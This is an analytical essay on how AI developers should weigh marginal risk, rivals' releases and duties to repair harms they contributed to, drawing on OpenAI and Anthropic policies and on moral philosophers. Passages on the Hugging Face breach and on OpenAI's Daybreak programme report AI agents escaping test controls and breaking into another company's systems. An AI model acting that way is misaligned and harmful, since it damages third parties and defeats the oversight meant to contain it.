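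Before a release, developers often measure their contribution as marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and other developers' models already make possible. If the yearly chance of a serious attack is 10% without the model and 12% with it, the marginal risk is 2 percentage points. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for judging open-weight models in this way. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

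1. Specify the threat, including who might attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the open model adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework makes it harder to blame a model for information that anyone could already find with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues used it to show that earlier studies of misuse often disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. They also concluded that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A lack of evidence that a model adds risk therefore does not show that it adds none.

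Assessing marginal risk means applying the simple counterfactual test in advance, and it has the same weakness when a harm is overdetermined. If two rivals have already released models that are good enough for the attack, the third developer can correctly report a marginal risk of zero.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with everything available today, or with the tools that existed in some fixed year. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release last month cannot make a dangerous model look harmless. (OpenAI also uses a 2021 baseline in its "net new" criterion for choosing which risks to track.)

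### Whether "others would do it anyway" is an excuse

The replaceability argument extends the idea of marginal risk. A developer argues that if it doesn't build a dangerous model, somebody else will, so it does nothing wrong by going first. This is a much stronger reason to think that holding back would do little good than to think that the developer is blameless.

Holding back a model would avert no harm if a rival would release an equivalent one on the same day, but the rival would usually release it later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a model would lead to $10 million of harm a month and the nearest rival is three months behind, holding back would avert $30 million of harm.

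Three months may be worth more than that if others use them well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. For example, a hospital that needs ten weeks to replace its software would be safe from an attack that came after twelve.

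Holding back may also change what rivals do. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a story about how the world might react if Anthropic stopped, argues that a unilateral pause would have a huge impact and that it is far from obvious that worse actors would carry on. According to a summary by a centre at Fudan University, Anthropic itself proposed a coordinated slowdown but thought that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough to show what its rivals would do.

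A developer can still be blamed for a harm that would have happened without it. A thief who steals a radio from an unlocked car can't excuse himself by pointing to another thief twenty metres behind him. The owner would have lost her radio either way, but he is the one who took it. Chockler and Halpern's measure reduces a developer's responsibility when others have made the same harm possible, though never to zero. That reduction is based on what the other developers actually did. A prediction that someone else would have done the same if the developer had refused is a weaker excuse, especially if nobody can check it.

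Replaceability can justify an act when whoever would otherwise do it would cause more harm. Suppose a careless rival is about to win a contract to run hospital software, with an expected harm of $100 million. If a careful developer wins it instead, the expected harm falls by $40 million to $60 million, and hardly anyone would blame that developer for taking part. The justification holds only if the careful developer takes the rival's place. If both end up selling to hospitals, or the competition leads the rival to skip its tests, the careful developer may have added to the harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether a careful developer displaces careless rivals or adds to the harm in this way.

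When a developer decides where to put its staff, whether a harm would happen without its model matters mainly because it affects how much harm their work would prevent. If criminals can already download an equivalent model, another engineer on the developer's own misuse filters may prevent very little, while one who helps hospitals fix their software would protect them whichever model criminals use. Whether the developer owes extra effort to harms it has contributed to is a separate question.

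### OpenAI's rule on rivals' releases

OpenAI has written a version of the replaceability argument into its policy. Section 4.3 of the *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" that it opens a new one. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the baseline risk so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

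- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The rule makes sense as a judgement about how much good the safeguards do, since one developer's safeguards protect little if a rival permanently goes without them. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and the public announcement would let others object.

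The conditions are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI itself judges whether the increase in risk is meaningful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, complains that the policy's standard for High safeguards is very vague and that it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell what the standard requires, they will struggle to tell how far OpenAI has lowered it. A promise to keep better safeguards than the worst developer is also weak when that developer has almost none.

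The rule may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic gave up a broader commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 2.1 (2025) had publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

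Anthropic explains why in version 3.4 of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. It describes a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on many developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

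The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
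- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers the most likely problem, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

Critics have mostly objected to the loss of a firm promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable, though he gives it credit for admitting the change. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that if the old promise had always depended on rivals making the same one, Anthropic could have written that down.

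Anthropic argues that pausing alone would do less good, or even make matters worse. It does not claim to be less responsible for what its own models do. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare itself with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. These rules make the argument harder to use, but the people who apply them all belong to Anthropic or its trust.

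Anthropic later delayed training a model, although neither commitment formally required this, as far as its announcement shows. Amodei revealed the delay in an essay of 30 November 2026, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the delay was at least six weeks, that it was mainly to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. A developer in a close race can evidently exercise some restraint, but six weeks is much shorter than the pause that a serious unsolved safety problem might require.

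### How each developer can be right while the total grows

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 5%. Five developers release models one after another, and each release adds 2 percentage points. All five follow the same rule, which permits a release if its marginal risk is at most 3 points.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Marginal risk | Rise above the original 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
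| 1 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 11% | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 13% | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

Each developer reports its marginal risk correctly and obeys the rule, but the risk triples. The same could happen if several companies adopted section 4.3. Each could weaken its safeguards a little, find that the change added no meaningful risk, and remain safer than the rival it named.

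A fixed baseline would stop the process earlier, because the second release would already break a 3-point limit on the total rise above 5%. The second developer could fairly complain about how the burden is shared, since it added only 2 points and the first had used up most of the allowance, but that doesn't make the higher total safe. A regulator needs the fixed baseline to limit the total. The current baseline is the one a developer needs if it wants to know what its own restraint would achieve.

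Predictions about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers each expect to gain $3 billion from an early release, and each early release costs both of them $2 billion through accidents and lost public trust. Whatever its rival does, a developer is $1 billion better off if it releases early. Both therefore release early, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. Axios calls the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for this pattern. Each developer correctly predicted that the other would go ahead, partly because the other reasoned the same way.

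The solution is for each developer to hold back on condition that the others do. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that, on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar, but it applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If every company waited for that evidence before becoming careful, none would ever have to start.

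## Whether a party owes more for harms it has contributed to

A developer can know how much it contributed to a harm and still not know what it owes as a result. Suppose two hospitals have lost their patient records in cyberattacks. The developer's AI agents broke into one, and criminals using another company's model broke into the other. The developer can spare one engineer, who would do as much good at either hospital. Most people would send her to the one the developer's agents attacked. It is harder to say what the developer should do if she would do twice as much good at the other hospital, or ten times as much.

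### The contribution principle

According to the contribution principle, people have a duty to deal with a severe hardship if they have contributed or are contributing to it. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry, 2005) describes this as a widely held view about hardship abroad. People who accept it usually also think this duty is stricter than the duty to help with a harm they had no part in.

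Barry and Øverland's *Responding to Global Poverty* divides the strictness of a duty into two parts. A duty is constraining to the extent that neither the sacrifice it requires of you nor the good you could do instead excuses breaking it. It is demanding to the extent that you must make sacrifices to put things right after breaking it. The duty not to break a stranger's arm is strict in both ways, unlike the duty not to be rude, which you may break to avoid a large loss and can usually make up for with an apology.

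A stricter duty raises the limit on what a party has to spend. Barry and Øverland call this limit the "required cost" and compare it with the "necessary cost", the cost of solving the problem. The party has a duty to solve the problem only if the necessary cost is no higher than the required cost. Suppose restoring a hospital's records after an attack would cost $5 million. A developer that had nothing to do with the attack wouldn't have to restore them if its limit were $1 million, but a developer whose agents did the damage would have to if its limit were $20 million.

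Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, explains why contributing to a harm should make a duty stricter. People who do harm, or enable someone else to do it, usually "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have escaped the harm if those people had not been there. She can't say the same of a passer-by who failed to help her.

This reason weakens when the harm would have happened even if any one of the contributors had done nothing. In one of Barry's examples, ten people separately dump waste in a river and the water kills a woman, though the waste from any five would have been enough. Barry still thinks that each of the ten owes compensation and that we would rightly scoff at anyone who pleaded that she would have died anyway. He and Øverland treat the duty of someone who knows he made no difference as weaker than usual, but still much stricter than a bystander's.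 By that reasoning, a developer whose rivals had released equivalent models would owe the victims of an attack less than a sole supplier would, but more than a company that had released nothing.

Developers often won't know whether they contributed to a harm. In his 2005 paper, Barry argues against waiting for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard in criminal trials. He would rather err in favour of people in acute need, so he asks even those who only suspect that they contributed substantially to address the harm. If users of a developer's assistant became suicidal, the developer would have to act without waiting for a trial to settle whether the assistant was a cause. The rule is harder to apply to mild loneliness, because Barry's argument is about severe deprivation, and a company with millions of users could suspect itself of contributing to almost anything.

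Montero (2008), in *Global deprivation—whose duties?*, rejects the principle, even as a provisional guide. He considers the reply that states already have a duty not to do things that may cause acute deprivation. That reply points to a gap, because a party does not always owe something for a hardship it contributed to. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street, but few people think she owes him compensation. The principle is more plausible for harms that a party had a duty not to cause. A break-in by the developer's agents (risk A) is clearly such a harm. It is less clear that the developer wrongs workers by selling a tool that lets their employer automate a task (risk D).

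### Negative and positive duties

Much of the support for the principle comes from a distinction that Philippa Foot drew in a 1967 essay on abortion and double effect. Negative duties are duties not to injure people, and positive duties are duties to help them. Foot argued that negative duties are generally stricter, and used several examples to show how they interact:

- A hospital has a limited supply of a drug. It can save one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Both duties are positive, and the hospital should save the five.
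- The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Both duties are negative, and the driver should kill as few people as possible.
- A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient whom nobody can move. The duty to save the five is positive and the duty not to kill the one is negative, so the hospital must not make the gas.

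The numbers decide the first two cases but not the third. If only outcomes mattered, the hospital should make the gas.

Foot's examples are about doing harm, but a developer planning its safety work must also think about repairing harm. A duty not to break into computers would mean little if a company that violated it had no duty to repair the damage, so it is reasonable to think that the duty to repair shares some of the original duty's strictness, though perhaps not all of it. Breaking a man's arm to save two strangers' arms seems wrong, but it seems much less wrong for someone who has already broken the man's arm to treat the two strangers first.

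A developer can also meet most negative duties by stopping. If it switches off agents that break into other people's computers, it loses revenue, but the engineer is still free for other work. Foot's argument therefore supports restricting or withdrawing a harmful product more directly than it supports moving staff to work on it. If a developer keeps the agents running and says it has nobody free to help the hospitals, its shortage of staff is partly its own choice. Stopping is no longer an option once the damage is done, or once the developer has published a model's parameters.

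### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

Thomas Pogge used negative duties, which are duties not to harm, to argue for much more action on world poverty. On his account, people in rich countries harm the poor, rather than merely failing to help them, by upholding unjust international rules. For example, these rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and helps fund dictators. If other feasible rules would prevent much of the poverty, people who uphold the present ones are breaking a negative duty. Pogge could therefore reach a demanding conclusion without assuming a strong duty to be charitable.

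Barry and Øverland think Pogge stretches the idea of contribution too far, and they reject his comparison of affluent people to a negligent motorist who injures someone. They distinguish doing, enabling and allowing harm, rather than just harming and failing to help. A rich country enables harm, for example, when it sells weapons to a dictator who uses them on his own people. Barry calls knowingly supplying the means a particularly problematic way of contributing. Some philosophers influenced by Foot treat enabling a harm as no worse than allowing it. Barry and Øverland disagree because enablers, like people who do harm, give rise to it. They place enablers' duties between those of people who do harm and those of people who allow it.

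A developer that sells hacking tools to a customer it knows to be a criminal enables harm much as a country that arms a dictator does. Selling a general-purpose model to millions of people is a milder case, since the developer doesn't know which of them will misuse it.

The dispute with Pogge matters most for risk D. Suppose a developer lobbies against a law that would have protected workers' bargaining power, and the law fails. Under Pogge's broad idea of harm, the developer could be answerable for what the workers lose, because it helped uphold unjust rules. Under Barry and Øverland's narrower account, the developer would probably count as having enabled employers to take advantage of the workers, which still gives it a stricter duty than a company that stayed out of the debate.

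### The case that only the good done matters

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) starts from the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. You ought to pull the child out, even though you will muddy your clothes and did nothing to put the child there. Singer's principle is that if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. The strength of the duty depends on what is at stake and what the helper would have to sacrifice. If bystanders must already give up everything short of something comparably important, those who contributed to the harm can hardly owe much more.

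Barry and Øverland argue that bystanders owe less. In their view, people need to make only a moderate sacrifice to help someone in severe need, even if that person is right in front of them and nobody else can help. But they also argue that the duty grows if people ignore it. Someone who refuses to make a small donation that would have averted a famine must do more once people are starving. Similarly, a developer that repeatedly ignored hospitals' requests for cheap, simple help could come to owe them a good deal, even if it had never attacked one.

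Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* goes further than Singer's essay. Kagan argues that nobody has found a good defence of the ordinary ban on doing harm for the sake of a better result, and that we ought to do whatever has the best overall outcome. When a cyberattack forces a hospital to cancel an operation, the patient is just as badly off whoever built the model the attackers used. If an engineer at the developer could save either ten such patients from attacks by criminals or one from an attack by the developer's own agents, then on Kagan's view she should save the ten.

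Kagan also criticised the usual way of defending the distinction, which is to compare two cases that are alike except that one person does harm and the other allows it. If the first seems worse, philosophers conclude that doing harm is worse in general. Kagan called this inference the additive fallacy and objected that a factor can matter in one setting but not in another, or matter by a different amount. Foot's case of the patient in the next room may show that a hospital must not kill one person to save five, but it doesn't follow that a company dividing up its safety staff should count harms from its own products double.

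Kagan's view could require killing an innocent person to save two others. Most people find that harder to believe than the ban on harming. A developer can take his criticism of fixed weights seriously without accepting the rest of his view.

People who care only about results still have reasons to favour repair. A developer that expects to clean up its own accidents has more reason to prevent them. Its engineers may also fix its systems faster because they know them, and victims who see it repair the damage may be more willing to report the next problem. These reasons no longer apply if the harm is secret and will never happen again. The developer would still owe repair under the contribution principle, while on Kagan's view it should spend the money wherever it would do the most good.

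### A small harm of one's own or a larger one caused by others

Suppose the developer's agents have corrupted the accounts of several dozen small shops. The developer has switched the agents off, but an engineer who spent a year restoring the accounts would avert another $1 million in losses. If she instead spent the year helping hospitals block criminals who use another company's model, she would avert $10 million in losses. The contribution principle supports restoring the shops' accounts, while Singer's and Kagan's arguments support helping the hospitals.

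The answer depends on how strong the principle is. It could always put harms the party contributed to first. It could give them extra weight, for example by counting each dollar of such harm as three. Or it could matter only when the two options would do equal good.

| Harm averted: own, others' | Absolute priority | Triple weight | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, $1 million | Own | Own | Own |
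| $1 million, $2 million | Own | Own | Others' |
| $1 million, $10 million | Own | Others' | Others' |

Ordinary judgements about accidents best fit the view that responsibility for a harm gives it extra weight. If a driver knocks down a cyclist and breaks her wrist, and a stranger nearby is bleeding to death after a fall, the driver should go to the stranger, so responsibility can't take absolute priority. If the stranger has only a broken ankle, slightly worse than the wrist, most people would expect the driver to look after the cyclist. If responsibility were only a tie-breaker, the driver would go to the stranger, whose injury is worse.

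Absolute priority would also keep the developer from ever addressing harms from other causes, because a product with millions of users will always be doing some small harm to somebody. Limiting the priority to deaths and serious injuries would help, but the developer would still have to prevent one death from its own product before it prevented a thousand from other causes.

Even a developer that accepted only the tie-breaker would use it regularly, because estimates of AI risks are often vague. If the engineer would avert between $500,000 and $5 million of harm at the shops and between $1 million and $10 million at the hospitals, the developer may not be able to tell which is larger.

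Nobody has worked out how much extra weight a party should give to harms it contributed to. The cyclist example suggests a multiplier above one, but far too small to make a broken wrist outweigh a death. Barry and Øverland give more weight to harm a party did than to harm it enabled, and less if its part made no difference, but they don't supply figures. If Kagan is right about the additive fallacy, no single figure would suit every case.

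The developer may be able to avoid the choice by paying the shops to hire someone else. According to Barry and Øverland, a person who has seriously harmed an innocent owes more to that victim than to other people in the same state, so the developer would still owe the shops after protecting a hospital. But it owes them a remedy, which money can often provide. If other competent engineers are available, the developer can pay for the repairs and send its own engineer to the hospitals. This doesn't work for harms that can't be remedied, such as deaths, or for repairs that only the developer's staff can do.

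### Capacity, benefit and connection

Remedial responsibility is the duty to prevent or repair a harm, whoever caused it. Contribution to the harm is one possible ground for this duty, and capacity to help is another. If a child is drowning off a beach, the strongest swimmer should go in, even if someone else let the child wander off. Assigning work by capacity gets it done efficiently, but it also lets careless people pass their work to capable ones.

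Benefit is a third ground for owing more. A developer whose revenue rises when people spend longer with its assistant gains from the same design that makes some of them dependent (risk C). Barry and Øverland leave this ground out of their main argument but expect it to add significantly to what affluent people owe the poor. Benefit can't be enough by itself, though, since a plumber earns money from burst pipes without owing anything to the people whose homes flood.

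The political philosopher David Miller lists six connections to a victim that can give a party a duty to act: being morally to blame for the harm, being responsible for the outcome without blame, having merely caused it, having benefited from it, being able to help, and belonging to the same community. Miller doesn't rank them in advance. He thinks the party with the strongest connection in a particular case should act, and that several parties with similarly strong connections should share the work. This fits ordinary judgement well, but it gives little guidance when the party to blame is not the one able to help. Barry and Øverland mention another connection, which arises when long economic cooperation leaves one country especially vulnerable to another's conduct. A hospital that has built its work around one developer's model is similarly vulnerable to that developer's conduct.

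Iris Marion Young used connection differently, for injustices that have no single culprit. Her best-known example is the clothing industry, where factory workers endure dangerous conditions because thousands of shoppers, retailers and suppliers pursue low prices within the accepted rules. Blaming one shopper for this would make little sense. Young argued that everyone who takes part in the process shares a forward-looking responsibility to work together to change it. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. Her account suits the loss of workers' bargaining power, where it doesn't help to ask which company is guilty. However, when everyone shares a duty, each party can easily leave it to the others.

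The grounds can support different priorities for the four illustrative risks:

| Risk | Contribution | Capacity to reduce it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Own agents break in | Large | Large: it can restrict them | Income from the agents |
| B. Attack with another's model | None, or close to it | Large if it has security experts | Little, unless it sells defences |
| C. Dependence on own assistant | Large | Large: it can change the design | Income from heavy use |
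| D. Workers lose bargaining power | Small share | Small without government action | Income from automation |

A developer that considered only its contribution would neglect B, even if it employed some of the world's best security engineers. Considering only its capacity would lead it to neglect D, though it might earn more from D than from anything else on the list.

### Who should pay for climate change

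Governments and philosophers have argued about these grounds for decades over climate change. Under "polluter pays", countries bear the costs in proportion to their emissions, and under "ability to pay", in proportion to their wealth. The 1992 United Nations climate convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which includes both ideas but leaves open how to combine them.

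Suppose three countries have to find $10 billion for sea walls:

| Country | Share of emissions | Share of spare income | Polluter pays | Ability to pay | Half by each rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% | $5.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Y | 30% | 70% | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Z | 20% | 10% | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

Country Y can object to the ability-to-pay principle because it emitted less than X and would pay more than three times as much. It may also have become rich by using cleaner fuels. Countries X and Z can object to the polluter-pays principle because many of their emitters are dead and the early ones could not have known that the gas was harmful. Z may also be unable to pay without cutting spending on food or medicine. Defenders of polluter pays can answer that living citizens inherited the wealth that the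 emissions produced, but this bases the duty to pay on benefit instead of contribution.

The political philosopher Simon Caney combines the rules. He argues that polluters should pay for the harm we can fairly charge to them, unless paying would push them into poverty, and that wealthy people should cover the rest. The last column shows the result if we can fairly charge each country for half its emissions. Among the wealthy, Caney asks more of those whose wealth came from injustice.

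The main objections to the polluter-pays principle are weaker for AI. The leading developers still exist, they are rich, and they have written at length about the dangers of their own models, so they can't plead ignorance. But harm from AI is harder to measure than harm from carbon dioxide, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and there is no equivalent unit for AI models. The ability-to-pay principle is also useful when the responsible developer can't pay. If a small company publishes a dangerous model and goes bankrupt, its victims still need help, and only governments and richer developers can provide it.

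### What the Delphi panel meant by responsibility

The best evidence of whom AI specialists hold responsible is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 experts rated several kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. People affected by AI systems they don't use received median ratings of 2 to 3 for most risks.

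Vulnerability followed almost the opposite pattern. The experts gave users and affected people medians of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, but gave developers only 3 to 4, mostly for their exposure to lawsuits, reputational damage and new rules. Saeri and colleagues note the same pattern in aviation and medicines, where the public bears the danger and manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent it. In those industries, mandatory standards and liability give companies a reason to act. For AI, such arrangements are new or missing, so a developer pays for its safety work while most of the benefit goes to others.

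Without further safeguards, the experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as one that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Even with pragmatic mitigation, they put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. These are separate estimates for overlapping risks, so they don't imply that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though one of them counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths.

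The responsibility ratings give only limited support to the contribution principle, because they cover more than contribution. The panel defined an actor's responsibility as a combination of its obligation (how far it should lead efforts against the risk), its capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and its causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The paper's introduction instead defines causal influence as being the actor whose failure to act lets the harm happen. That definition treats allowing a harm as a kind of causing it. Foot resists this step, as do Barry and Øverland.

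The experts gave a mixture of reasons for assigning responsibility. One held developers primarily responsible because they choose a model's design and settings, which is an argument from contribution. Another argued from capacity, comparing developers to social media platforms and calling them "the best point of intervention". A third thought governments had even more responsibility than companies because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. All three could give a score of 5 and still disagree about what a developer should do first. If a developer causes one risk that it can barely reduce, and could easily reduce another that it did not cause, the two might get the same score, though the first would take priority based on contribution and the second based on capacity.

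Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, since it depends on how much weight people give to close and distant causes rather than on missing facts. More surveys therefore wouldn't resolve it. They also warn that if many actors share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others.

The responsibility scores also vary too little to rank a developer's own risks. If the developer multiplied each risk's severity by a responsibility score of 4 or 5, a 5 would raise the result by only 25% compared with a 4. The panel did not measure urgency, since nobody asked how much harm a year's delay would do. Overreliance ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity, and neither rank shows whether the experts cared that developers' own products cause the harm.

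The study also has smaller limitations. Only 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds, and they rated only the risks they knew, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. About four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. The ratings are good evidence that informed people expect a lot from developers, but weak evidence about why, which a developer would need to know before ranking a harm of its own above a larger one caused by others.

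### Daybreak as repair or as help

OpenAI's cyber defence programme, Daybreak, shows how hard the grounds are to separate in practice. Launched in 2026, it gives approved security teams access to AI models that find and fix software flaws. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

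Two months earlier, OpenAI's research models had escaped the controls on a test and, as OpenAI acknowledges, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admits the incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed this risk in July. OpenAI announced the $1 billion on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it classifies as Critical for cyberattacks. These facts suggest that Daybreak addresses a danger OpenAI helped to create.

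There is also evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman points to old flaws in human-written software and to open-weight models from various companies, which he estimates are only a few months behind the best models. OpenAI's announcement attributes the threat to "models around the world" and does not mention the break-in at Hugging Face. A company has an interest in describing a danger this way, but the description is at least partly true, because water utilities had weak security before OpenAI existed.

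Daybreak is probably part repair and part help. It could count as repair for the rise in everyone's risk of attack, to the extent that OpenAI's models and research caused that rise. It is not repair for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the money goes to water utilities and banks. Suppose AI has added $600 million to the expected yearly damage from attacks on these organisations, and OpenAI's share is a tenth, or $60 million. If Daybreak averts $200 million of damage in a year, the first $60 million repairs OpenAI's own contribution and the other $140 million is help. If it averts only $20 million, OpenAI still owes $40 million, however large the announced budget.

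The $1 billion budget for OpenAI's Daybreak is a poor guide to the harm averted, since most of it is not cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how large a discount this represents. It also argues that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". The results for open-source software, which volunteers and small teams maintain, are more concrete. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, reviews of 65 projects had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches by November, and maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches. These results show that OpenAI can help fix flaws regardless of who caused them.

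What OpenAI may charge for Daybreak depends partly on whether it is repairing harm it contributed to or helping with harm it did not cause. OpenAI charges verified government bodies half the commercial price for the standard version and full price for the specialised models. A shop unconnected to a gas leak would be generous to sell detectors at half price, but a landlord whose neglected pipes caused the leak should not charge his tenants even that. BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI warns of the dangers of AI and sells protection against them. The complaint is weaker where the work is free. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company is patching open-source code for free, and that this work included a $1.2 million search of the Linux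 kernel.

The answer also affects who should receive help and for how long. If OpenAI is only helping, it may choose the organisations it can protect most cheaply and stop when the six months are over. If it is repairing a risk that it raised, it should start with the people its models have put in most danger, wherever they live, and continue until it has offset its share of the risk. Convenience easily justifies starting in the United States as help, but to justify starting there as repair, OpenAI would need evidence that the added danger is greatest there.

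Even if Daybreak averts far more damage than OpenAI has caused, OpenAI still has to control its own agents, just as someone who has paid for a hundred strangers' operations still may not run over a pedestrian. OpenAI can meet this duty not to cause harm by restricting or pausing the agents, and neither would take an engineer away from the water utilities.

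## Priorities under human-rights due diligence

A developer can set priorities without first settling how much more it owes for harms it contributed to. The UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are the main international standard on companies' responsibility for human rights. Under them, what a company should do about a harm depends on its part in that harm, but which harm it should deal with first depends on severity and the effect of delay.

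John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, presented the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to the UN Human Rights Council. The Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, according to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), a guide to the principles. They apply to every company, whatever its size. But they create no new obligations under international law, according to the text in Shift's *About This Interactive Version*, so a developer is legally required to follow them only where other law says so.

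The principles describe a process called human-rights due diligence, in which a company finds out how it may harm people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and tells others what it did.

### Cause, contribute and linked

Principle 13, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces with its official commentary, covers three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The company may cause the harm or contribute to it alongside others. It may also be "directly linked" to a harm it did not contribute to, because a business partner, supplier or customer causes the harm in connection with the company's operations, products or services.

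Principles 19 and 22 set out what the company should do in each case:

| Involvement | Action on the harm | Help with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Stop or prevent the harm | Expected |
| Contributes to it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use leverage to reduce what remains | Expected |
| Linked to it | Use leverage, or try to gain some | Optional |

Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. For example, a company that rents out servers can tell a customer to stop an abuse or find another supplier. A company with no leverage may gain some by offering training or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would itself hurt people. It may stay longer if the partner supplies something essential that nobody else sells, but the more severe the abuse, the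 sooner it needs to see a change.

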